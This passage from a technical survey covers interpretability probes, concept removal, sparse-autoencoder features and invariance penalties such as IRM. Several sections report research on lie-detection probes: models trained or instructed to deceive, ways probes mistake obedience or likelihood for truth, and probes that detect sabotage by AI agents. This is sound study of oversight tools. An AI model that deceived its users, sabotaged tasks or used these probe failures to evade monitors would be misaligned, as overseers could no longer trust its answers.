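and letting the rest of the network continue from z′. For a linear output layer with weights w, this changes the score by −(v·z)(w·v). The change is zero for every input if w is at right angles to v, as it is for the network with weights (1, 0) and the direction (0, 1).

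Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words by removing information about each property. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's last layer, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no new classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words and, as a control, did the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

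| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |

BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any information was removed from its last layer. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did, but removing information about where phrases start did not reduce it. The last layer therefore encodes where phrases start without needing that information to predict words, though earlier layers may use it.

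These figures are for text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point from 57.7%. The conclusion therefore applies only to one layer and one task.

Newer experiments on larger models support the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.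 Part of this gap arose because the researchers had picked the shared features partly for their influence. When they chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, removing shared features changed 12% of the answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

How well a probe can read a concept and how much the model uses it can also change differently during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small language models. Probes usually became steadily more accurate, but the sensitivity of the model's loss to the probes' directions often peaked early and then fell, and for some concepts it rose again later.

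Removing a direction can also have no effect because the analyst chose the wrong one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed this with people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction that the model uses. They copied the activation along a direction from one person to another, rather than removing the direction, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match.

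An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but copying along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as without intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted them less well but lowered the error to 7.1, and a direction trained to change the output lowered it to 6.4. The unpenalised probe had put most of its weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary and which the model doesn't use. Llama-2 does use the birth year, even though intervening with that probe had no effect.

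### When concepts share directions

The opposite error, finding reliance where there is none, is likely when the nuisance is correlated with the signal. Suppose the procedure of Elazar and colleagues is applied, using natural photographs, to the network with weights (1, 0), which ignores the background. The first classifier predicts the background from n, so the procedure removes n. A second classifier can still predict the background from the shape in 820 of a thousand photographs, because the two agree that often. The procedure therefore removes s as well, and the network's accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, as if it had relied on the background.

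To control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input, retrained the output layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered. For one property, the grammatical relations between words, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information too. But this control would not detect the error in the cow example. The background alone predicts the animal 90% of the time, so giving it back would restore the original accuracy.

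Later methods remove less. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes one of them, LEACE, which prevents any linear classifier from predicting a concept while changing the representation as little as possible. It still has to remove whatever is correlated with the concept. In the example, the covariance of s and n is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and LEACE turns (s, n) into (s − 0.64n, 0). For a cow-like shape, the network's score falls from 1 to 0.36 on grass and rises to 1.64 on sand. The network's answer stays the same, but its score now depends on the background, which it did not before.

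Holstege and colleagues propose a projection that also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. They prove that preserving it makes no difference to predictions if one then retrains a linear output layer without a penalty, but it can matter for a model that stays frozen, as in a test of reliance. The projection doesn't solve the problem in the cow example, where the score for a cow-like shape stays at 1 on grass but rises to about 4.6 on sand. In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) instead keeps the edited representations close to those that occur naturally, but also names correlated concepts as the main difficulty.

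The example suggests fixing this by looking for the direction in data where the nuisance is randomised. The covariance of s and n is then zero, so all of these methods remove n without changing s.

Randomised data don't help if the network stores two concepts in overlapping directions. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that if the cosine between two directions is ρ, removing one leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, or 19% when ρ = 0.9. A slanted projection can remove one direction and fully preserve the other, but it has to amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 for the same ρ. If the two directions are exactly opposite, no linear method can separate them. In 30 small networks built this way, removing one feature more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other.

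Editing the input avoids having to find a direction in the representation. For example, recompressing a photograph changes its JPEG traces but leaves the objects in place, and it doesn't require knowing where the network stores either.

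## How can a probe be accurate and still measure the wrong concept?

A probe is a classifier with its own training set, so it can rely on a nuisance variable just as the network it examines can. This can happen even when the network represents the concept and the nuisance separately.

To train a probe for cows, an analyst runs pictures with and without cows through a network and records the activations z at one layer. The analyst then uses logistic regression to fit weights v and a constant b, aiming for a score v·z + b that is positive for pictures with cows and negative for the others. If the probe is accurate on held-out pictures from the same collection, analysts often take v to be the network's direction for "cow".

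### A perfect score with the wrong weights

Consider again the network that stores shape and background as z = (s, n), with +1 for a cow-like shape and for grass. This time the shape always matches the animal, while the background still matches it in 90% of the pictures. One common type of probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The averages are (1, 0.8) for cows and (−1, −0.8) for camels, so the probe's score is proportional to s + 0.8n:

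| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| **Camel** | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The probe classifies every picture correctly, including those with unusual backgrounds. But moving a cow from grass to sand lowers the score by 1.6, almost as much as replacing the cow with a camel, which lowers the score by 2. In a real network, activations also vary for other reasons, and that variation would cause errors first on the pictures with unusual backgrounds, whose scores are close to zero.

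If grass and sand were equally common for both animals, the averages would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe would use shape alone. The network is the same in both cases, so the probe's reliance on the background comes entirely from the probe's training set. Researchers often call such a probe confounded, although the correlation usually comes from how the analyst selected the examples rather than from a common cause.

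Klein (2026) states the problem in general form in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let the concept T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and let α lie between 0 and 1. The scores T and T + αN both rank every example with the concept above every example without it, so both have an AUROC of 1, even though the second also depends on N. AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

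An older check on probes doesn't detect whether a probe uses the background. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang et al.) describes the check, in which researchers assign random labels to words and test whether a probe can learn those too. If it can, its accuracy on the real concept may come from memorising words. A probe that uses the background would pass, because the background doesn't help it learn random labels.

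### Probes trained without the concept

In November 2025 Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can be without seeing its concept. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then made a deliberately misaligned probe:

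1. They ran the ordinary probe on further pictures that did not contain the object.
2. They collected 50 that the probe wrongly classified as containing it.
3. They trained a new probe to separate these false positives from the 50 original pictures without the object.
4. They tested both probes on the same held-out pictures, half of which contained the object.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. An accuracy of 74% therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned from any examples of its concept. The false positives for "car" contained roads and buildings, and those for "building" suggested that the sky influenced the probe's predictions.

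The mean cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62. At that value, about 38% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The highest similarity the researchers list for two different concepts is 0.535, for countertops and toilets. They conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The similarity and accuracy make the experiment look like stronger evidence for this conclusion than it is. The ordinary probe selected the false positives, so they all lie on the positive side of its boundary, and both probes used the same negative examples. A classifier trained on another classifier's answers tends to learn the same direction, whatever that direction represents. Some of the similarity and accuracy would therefore remain even if the ordinary probe had learned the right concept imperfectly.

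Tests with altered pictures give more direct evidence. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Changes in the network's own response to the object may explain part of this drop, but not all of it, because another type of probe, trained to mark where the object is in the picture, fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Choosing between the probes by their accuracy on the original pictures would therefore have favoured the type that was worse at recognising objects on new backgrounds.

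The training data allowed such differences because many directions can separate the examples perfectly. The layer had far more activations than the 100 training examples, and logistic regression separated those examples perfectly for all 148 concepts. Training on more examples, up to 250 per class, improved the ordinary probes on both original and altered pictures. Probes based on the difference between averages didn't improve, since a few counterexamples hardly change an average.

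### How much the score moves with the nuisance

Klein measured the same problem in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of a concept and a nuisance variable. For each pair, Klein trained 70 probes on texts in which the concept and the nuisance variable agreed 90% of the time. The probes differed in layer and fitting method.

Klein then compared the probes' scores before and after edits intended to change only the nuisance. The table shows the average shift as a percentage of the gap between the concept's two classes. It includes only probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

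| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a restaurant's service | Verdict on its food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 3–12% | 2–11% |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 6–25% |

Rewriting only the comments on food could move a "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. Checking that the probes respond to their concept wouldn't have exposed this, because edits to the service verdict moved the score of every highly accurate probe by about the full gap between opposite verdicts.

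First-person wording is about equally common in negative (66%) and positive (68%) reviews of ordinary products. The probes relied on it only because Klein had selected training reviews in which it correlated with sentiment. When the probes were trained on balanced data, the average shift was at most 8% of the gap, both for product reviews and for surgeons and nurses.

Balancing was less effective for the restaurant reviews, where shifts of up to 28% remained in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's directions for service and food overlap. If the concept changes the activations by u and the nuisance changes them by w, a difference-of-averages probe trained on balanced data scores along u. Changing the nuisance then moves the score by u·w, while changing the concept moves it by u·u. If u and w have equal length, the ratio of these shifts is the cosine of the angle between u and w, which was between 0.65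 and 0.83 for service and food. Logistic regression can reduce this effect by using a direction closer to perpendicular to w.

An analyst who has labels for the nuisance can choose a better probe without editing any text. Klein selected the probe that did best on examples where concept and nuisance disagreed. For surgeons and nurses in Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the shift from 22% to 13% with almost no loss of accuracy. The shift fell to 3% when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the gender direction. These figures depend on the quality of the edits, most of which only language models had checked.

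Testing a probe on texts from another source can also reveal the problem. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict language learners' proficiency. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the probes beat a simple baseline by 0.141 on texts like those in training but by only 0.043 on other collections. The paper attributes the smaller gain to correlations between proficiency, language and topic.

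### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A lie-detection probe uses a language model's activations to estimate whether the model's answer is truthful. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data are pairs in which the model produces the same statement, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to deceive. With such pairs, a feature other than truth can easily separate the classes, especially since lying was among the weakest features in the training contests described earlier.

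*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies an extreme case of this confounding. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the secret bit always equals the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be measuring either. In conversations with the rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the expected answer gives higher scores when the secret bit is 0 than when it is 1.

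Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival in every test. A probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. An analyst with only the first probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

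The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including some with the rival, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt.

When the two agree perfectly in the training data, a probe may track either one. Two other models always gave the rival the same answer, regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

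### A stress test for lie detectors

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Every question was a yes-or-no question that the character would get wrong. For example, the researchers asked a Ptolemaic astronomer whether the Earth travels around the Sun.

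Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. A language model filtered the pairs of answers, and the first author checked the remaining ones, leaving 8,916 answers.

The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. The researchers chose this definition because users receive the same false information whether or not the model is playing a part.

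In this dataset, every true answer follows the assistant's system prompt (the instruction that opens the conversation) and every false one follows a character's system prompt, so a role-play detector would score perfectly. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both the true and false answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true.

The shared prompt also turns two other cues against the truth. A false answer is now what the model would normally say, and it complies with the instruction to play the character. The researchers therefore built three more datasets, in each of which a different cue consistently favours the false answer:

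- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points. After 16 rounds, mostly with false answers, another false answer is much more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

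The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and labels each probe by its training data. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
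| Role-play with a reason to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 under the shared prompt. Inserting an answer that the model would not have given is not enough to explain the fall, because the same probe scored 0.991 with both answers placed after the assistant's prompt instead. In that setting, the true answer is again the more likely and more compliant one.

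All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked every false answer above every true one in the persona-belief test, so it was hardly better at detecting truth.

The training data may explain why obedience was such a common substitute for truth. In the first probe's data, the user asked the model to state a fact, so true statements obeyed the request and false ones didn't. The second probe in the table was trained only on true facts, so truth never varied between its two classes. The classes differed in the instruction, and therefore in whether stating a true fact obeyed it.

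### Rebuilding the training data

Von Klinski and colleagues started with the data for the first probe in the table, which consists of statements about city locations and the meanings of Spanish words, in positive and negated form. They added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements, and a third format, in which the system prompt instructs the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly. For example, the model must answer "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive.

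In these questions, the true answer is both disobedient and unlikely. The models gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability they assigned to the two options. Truth and obedience still match in most of the training data, but the new questions make up a third of it, and a probe that uses obedience alone now gets that third wrong.

The resulting probe scored 0.980 with the original prompts and 0.976 with the shared one. The improvement came from the instructed false answers, not the new topic. Adding those answers to the two original topics alone raised the score under the shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.975, and the score on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. The old and new probes read the same layer and used the same fitting method, so the activations must have contained a direction for truth that fitting on the old training data had not isolated.

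The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weaker evidence, because the researchers designed the new training data to remove two of the three cues tested. The character dataset is a better test of whether the probe generalises, although likelihood and compliance are also negatively correlated with truth there.

Results from the other models show that probes can also rely on cues other than these three. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confounder tests. It also scored 1.000 on the characters with their original prompts, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. It must have relied on another cue, which the researchers have not identified.

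The study's own probe averaged at least 0.900 on each of the three models with either kind of prompt, but it scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 with the shared prompt. On the same model, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompts averaged 0.934, against 0.900 for the study's probe. The study also covers only single questions, whereas models can drift into a character over a long conversation.

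Probes can still be useful monitors. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), falsehood probes detected more steps of sabotage by AI agents than a separate language model did at the same 1% false alarm rate, and they kept improving as the training set grew to 153,000 examples.

### Supposed reasoning features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. It learns these features without labels, so it avoids the kind of confounded training set that misleads probes. Analysts still have to decide what each feature means, often by comparing its activity in two collections of text. If a feature is more active in step-by-step reasoning than in ordinary text, they may call it a reasoning feature. But reasoning texts also contain more words such as "wait" and "let", which could explain the difference.

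In January 2026 Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, gave a theoretical reason to expect such mistakes. A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct an activation h from features W with strengths z while keeping most strengths at zero. They write the quantity to minimise as

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

When the features are at right angles, the penalty shrinks each strength by λ/2 and sets any below λ/2 to zero. Suppose that a cue such as "wait" contributes a strength of 1 in one direction. The reasoning varies from text to text, so suppose its contribution has the same total size but is spread randomly over 900 directions, with a typical strength of 0.033 in each. If λ = 0.2, the cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.9, but the reasoning's contribution keeps less than 0.3% of its squared size. This idealised calculation leaves out how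 sparse autoencoders learn their features, so Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each feature, they took a few of the words or short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this significantly increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the features.

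That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. It is also based on the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

The researchers took 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words and asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detected and to write counterexamples. One type contained no reasoning but raised the feature's activity above half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The other paraphrased a reasoning text, keeping its meaning but reducing the activity to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each type.

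None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

This standard is demanding because a feature that responds to most reasoning but misses a few unusual paraphrases would fail it. Ma and colleagues point out that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features, or mix it with verbal cues in a single feature. Their results count against calling any of the tested features a "reasoning feature", but don't show that the models lack an internal representation of reasoning.

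*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced the scores of several probes for Gemma-2-2B to individual features. For a sentiment probe trained on film reviews, the most informative feature was almost equally active in positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. Such a feature can't separate positive from negative film reviews, but it could shift every score on another kind of text. For a truthfulness probe, an important feature responded to the names of cities and countries, which appeared in many of the false statements in its dataset.

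## Can a training penalty produce invariance?

A developer who knows that a model relies on a nuisance can change the training objective. Training then minimises

average loss + λ · penalty,

where the penalty measures how strongly the output depends on the nuisance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the cow example, using the background lowers the best possible log loss by 0.146 nats, so the weighted penalty for using it has to exceed that amount.

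Ideally, the penalty would compare a model's outputs within counterfactual pairs, but most datasets contain none, so developers penalise statistical patterns in ordinary data instead. Some penalties require the nuisance to be recorded for every example, such as whether each photograph shows grass or sand. Others require only a record of which environment each example came from.

### Penalties for a recorded nuisance

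Veitch and colleagues derived which pattern to penalise. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, lists the conditions a predictor f must satisfy if it is counterfactually invariant to a nuisance N. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

| How the data arose | Example | Necessary condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | A film's star rating shapes the text of the review; the nuisance is the film's genre | f(X) ⊥ N given Y |
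| The input causes the label, with possible confounding but no selection | The text of a product review earns helpful votes; the nuisance is sentiment | f(X) ⊥ N |
| The input causes the label, with possible selection but no confounding | The same votes, in a dataset that leaves out negative reviews with few votes | f(X) ⊥ N given Y |

The proof starts from the fact that an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the nuisance doesn't affect. The condition on f(X) therefore follows from how that part relates to the nuisance.

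Suppose horror fans give lower ratings than fans of romantic comedies, and low ratings lead to harsher wording. Harsh wording is then correlated with genre, but only through the rating, so the correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating.

In the example of predicting helpful votes, suppose that clarity is the part of a review that sentiment doesn't affect. Clear writing earns votes, and the type of product influences both votes and sentiment. Clarity and sentiment are then independent across all reviews, but not among reviews with many votes. Book buyers vote more often, so an unclear review with many votes is probably about a book, and therefore probably positive.

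Selection reverses this. If the dataset leaves out negative reviews with few votes, the remaining negative reviews are clearer than average, because clarity helped them get votes. Comparing only reviews with similar numbers of votes removes the correlation. This case also requires the signal to be enough to predict the label once the nuisance is known.

Veitch and colleagues turn the conditions into penalties using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that is zero only if they are identical. For a nuisance with two values, the marginal penalty is

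MMD( P(f(X) | N = 0), P(f(X) | N = 1) ).

The conditional penalty computes the same distance separately for the examples with each label and adds the results. Both penalties can be estimated from each small batch during training.

### What the wrong penalty does

An animal's species causes its shape in a photograph, so the conditional penalty is the right one for cows and camels. For a yes-or-no answer, both penalties depend only on the gap between how often the model answers "cow" on grass and on sand. The table shows this gap for the three earlier predictors and a fourth, which answers "cow" for every cow-like shape on sand, 22% of cow-like shapes on grass, and no camel-like shapes.

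| Predictor | Accuracy | Gap over all photographs | Gap among cows | Gap among camels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, with ties broken at random | 90% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fourth predictor | 59% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The conditional penalty is zero for the shape-only predictor and positive for the other three. It works perfectly in this example because a predictor with no gap among cows or among camels must answer "cow" equally often on both backgrounds for any given shape, and the most accurate such predictor uses shape alone.

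The marginal penalty is positive for the shape-only predictor because cow-like shapes are more common on grass. The fourth predictor is as accurate as any with a marginal penalty of zero, but it is right only 59% of the time. It still relies on the background, since moving a cow-like shape from sand to grass usually changes its answer. Using the wrong penalty therefore loses most of the signal and does not make the predictor invariant to the background.

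Both penalties work only if the training data include exceptions to the correlation. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, developers couldn't compute the conditional penalty, because there would be no cows on sand to compare with the cows on grass. They could still compute the marginal penalty, but the gap would be 0.8 for the shape-only predictor and 1 for the background-only one, so it would penalise the signal almost as heavily as the nuisance.

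### Tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by training BERT on Amazon reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, BERT predicted the rating from the text, and the nuisance was an artificial variable that changed common words, such as "the" to "thexxxxx". The variable matched the rating in 30% of the reviews, so it was informative. The conditional penalty is the appropriate one here because the rating causes the text. With that penalty, switching the artificial variable changed the predicted rating in as few as 1.4% of reviews. The lowest figure with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy.

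Two further experiments treated sentiment as the nuisance and used the star rating as a proxy for it. In one, the model predicted helpful votes, which the text causes. In the other, it predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing", a task in which the type of product influences the text. The researchers then replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the model's outputs less sensitive to these changes, but in the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive.

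The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between sentiment and label changed. The two matched 30% of the time in training. When they matched 80% of the time in the test data, the ordinary model for helpful votes did worse than chance. Models with a low value of the matching penalty lost much less accuracy, although they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

A theorem supports this result. When the label causes the input, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training population also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors in any population that differs only in the non-causal link between label and nuisance. This requires each label to be equally common in both populations. The other two cases need additional assumptions.

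The researchers also used MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" correlate with contradictions. Annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of label and negation, but the marginal penalty did not. When λ was too large, the model gave the same answer for every pair, which satisfies every independence condition but results in zero accuracy on the worst combination.

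### Adversaries and other measures of dependence

MMD is only one way to measure dependence. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the nuisance from the representation. The main network learns its task while making the adversary fail, by minimising

task loss − λ · adversary's loss.

If even the best possible adversary can only guess the nuisance, the representation is independent of it. But a real adversary may fail because it is too small or poorly trained. For example, Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear layer against an adversary, but JPEG settings remained readable well above chance. Developers can make the penalty conditional on the label by giving the adversary the label, so that it gains nothing from label information in the representation.

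MMD is awkward to use when the nuisance has many values, because each batch has to be divided by every combination of label and nuisance. If the label or nuisance is continuous, such as the angle of a lamp, these groups can't be formed. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) compares three penalties for this situation. Two existing ones, HSCIC and CIRCE, measure conditional dependence with kernels, which are functions that score how similar two examples are. The paper introduces the third, which uses conditional distance correlation, a measure that is zero exactly when two variables are independent given a third variable.

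In one test, a network estimated the pose of a face, with the direction of the light as the nuisance variable. The researchers created the correlation by keeping only training pictures in which pose and light were suitably related. The three penalties performed about equally well on test pictures without this correlation, and they were also similar on simple drawn shapes. On simulated three-dimensional objects with five nuisance variables, the new penalty did slightly better than HSCIC, and CIRCE did poorly. The choice of distance therefore seems to matter less than the choice between a marginal and a conditional penalty. The new penalty has fewer settings to tune, but its computation grows with the cube of the batch size instead of the square.

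### Independence without invariance

Even a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. The classifier that combined the background with whether the frame number was odd or even made predictions that were independent of the background, but they changed in every counterfactual pair.

Fawkes and Evans work out how large this gap can be when the nuisance and the output each have two values, 0 and 1. For any given input, with everything except the nuisance held fixed, the output can respond to the nuisance in only four ways. Suppose that the output is 0 with probability p for both values of the nuisance, so independence holds. The four responses then have these frequencies:

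| Response to the nuisance | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | q |
| Always 1 | 1 − 2p + q |
| Copies the nuisance | p − q |
| Reverses the nuisance | p − q |

The data determine p but not q, because copying and reversing cancel out in the averages. The output stays the same in a fraction 1 − 2p + 2q of counterfactual pairs, and q can lie anywhere from max(0, 2p − 1) to p. If p = 0.5, the fraction can be anything from 0 to 100%, as noted earlier. If p = 0.9, it is at least 80%, but only because the output is nearly always 0 and so can rarely change.

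Fawkes and Evans also prove that among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, those with exact counterfactual invariance have measure zero. A model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over all the models that satisfy these conditions would almost never be invariant.

However, training favors models with low loss rather than drawing them at random. A model that copies the background on some photographs and reverses it on others usually makes worse predictions, so the training loss discourages this behavior. In the cow example, the loss and the conditional penalty together rule out every predictor except the shape-only one. This may be why the penalties worked in the experiments on reviews even without a guarantee. Because of the theorem, a low penalty still can't replace testing a model on counterfactual pairs.

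Kavak and colleagues state that conditional independence is *sufficient* for counterfactual invariance when the label causes the input. This doesn't contradict Fawkes and Evans, because the two papers define invariance differently. Kavak and colleagues consider average effects over groups of examples, and copying and reversing still cancel out in those averages.

Veitch and colleagues note that independence can also mislead if the training data lack some values of the nuisance, or if the analyst's causal model omits a variable that influences both the nuisance and the input.

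### Invariant risk minimisation

Often nobody has recorded the nuisance, or even identified it. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using differences between environments instead of nuisance labels. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs from one country and 80% from another, while the shape matches the animal in 90% from both. The change in the background's relation to the animal suggests that the background is a nuisance.

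Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ for which one classifier w is optimal in every environment at once. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

Here w ∘ Φ means computing the representation Φ and then applying the classifier w. For the usual loss functions, the constraint requires the average label for a given value of the representation to be the same in every environment. Shape meets this requirement, since 90% of cow-like shapes belong to cows in both countries. Background doesn't, because 90% of photographs with grass show cows in one country and 80% do in the other.

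The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ compute the prediction itself, multiply it by a fixed number w = 1, and minimise

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

This version is called IRMv1. The gradient measures whether making all predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in an environment. If so, the classifier isn't optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

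As an example, let the labels be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the loss be half the squared error. A predictor that outputs +c for grass and −c for sand has a gradient of

c² − c(2m − 1),

where m is how often the background matches the animal. Apart from the useless solution c = 0, the gradient is zero at c = 0.8 in the first country and at c = 0.6 in the second, so no single c avoids the penalty. For shape, c = 0.8 works in both.

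### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed it as follows:

1. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label, and digits from 5 to 9 get the other.
2. They flip 25% of the labels at random, so that no classifier can be more than 75% accurate from the digit's shape alone.
3. They colour each digit red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

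Colour is thus a better guide than shape in training and a misleading one in the test.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible predictor from shape | 75% | 75% |

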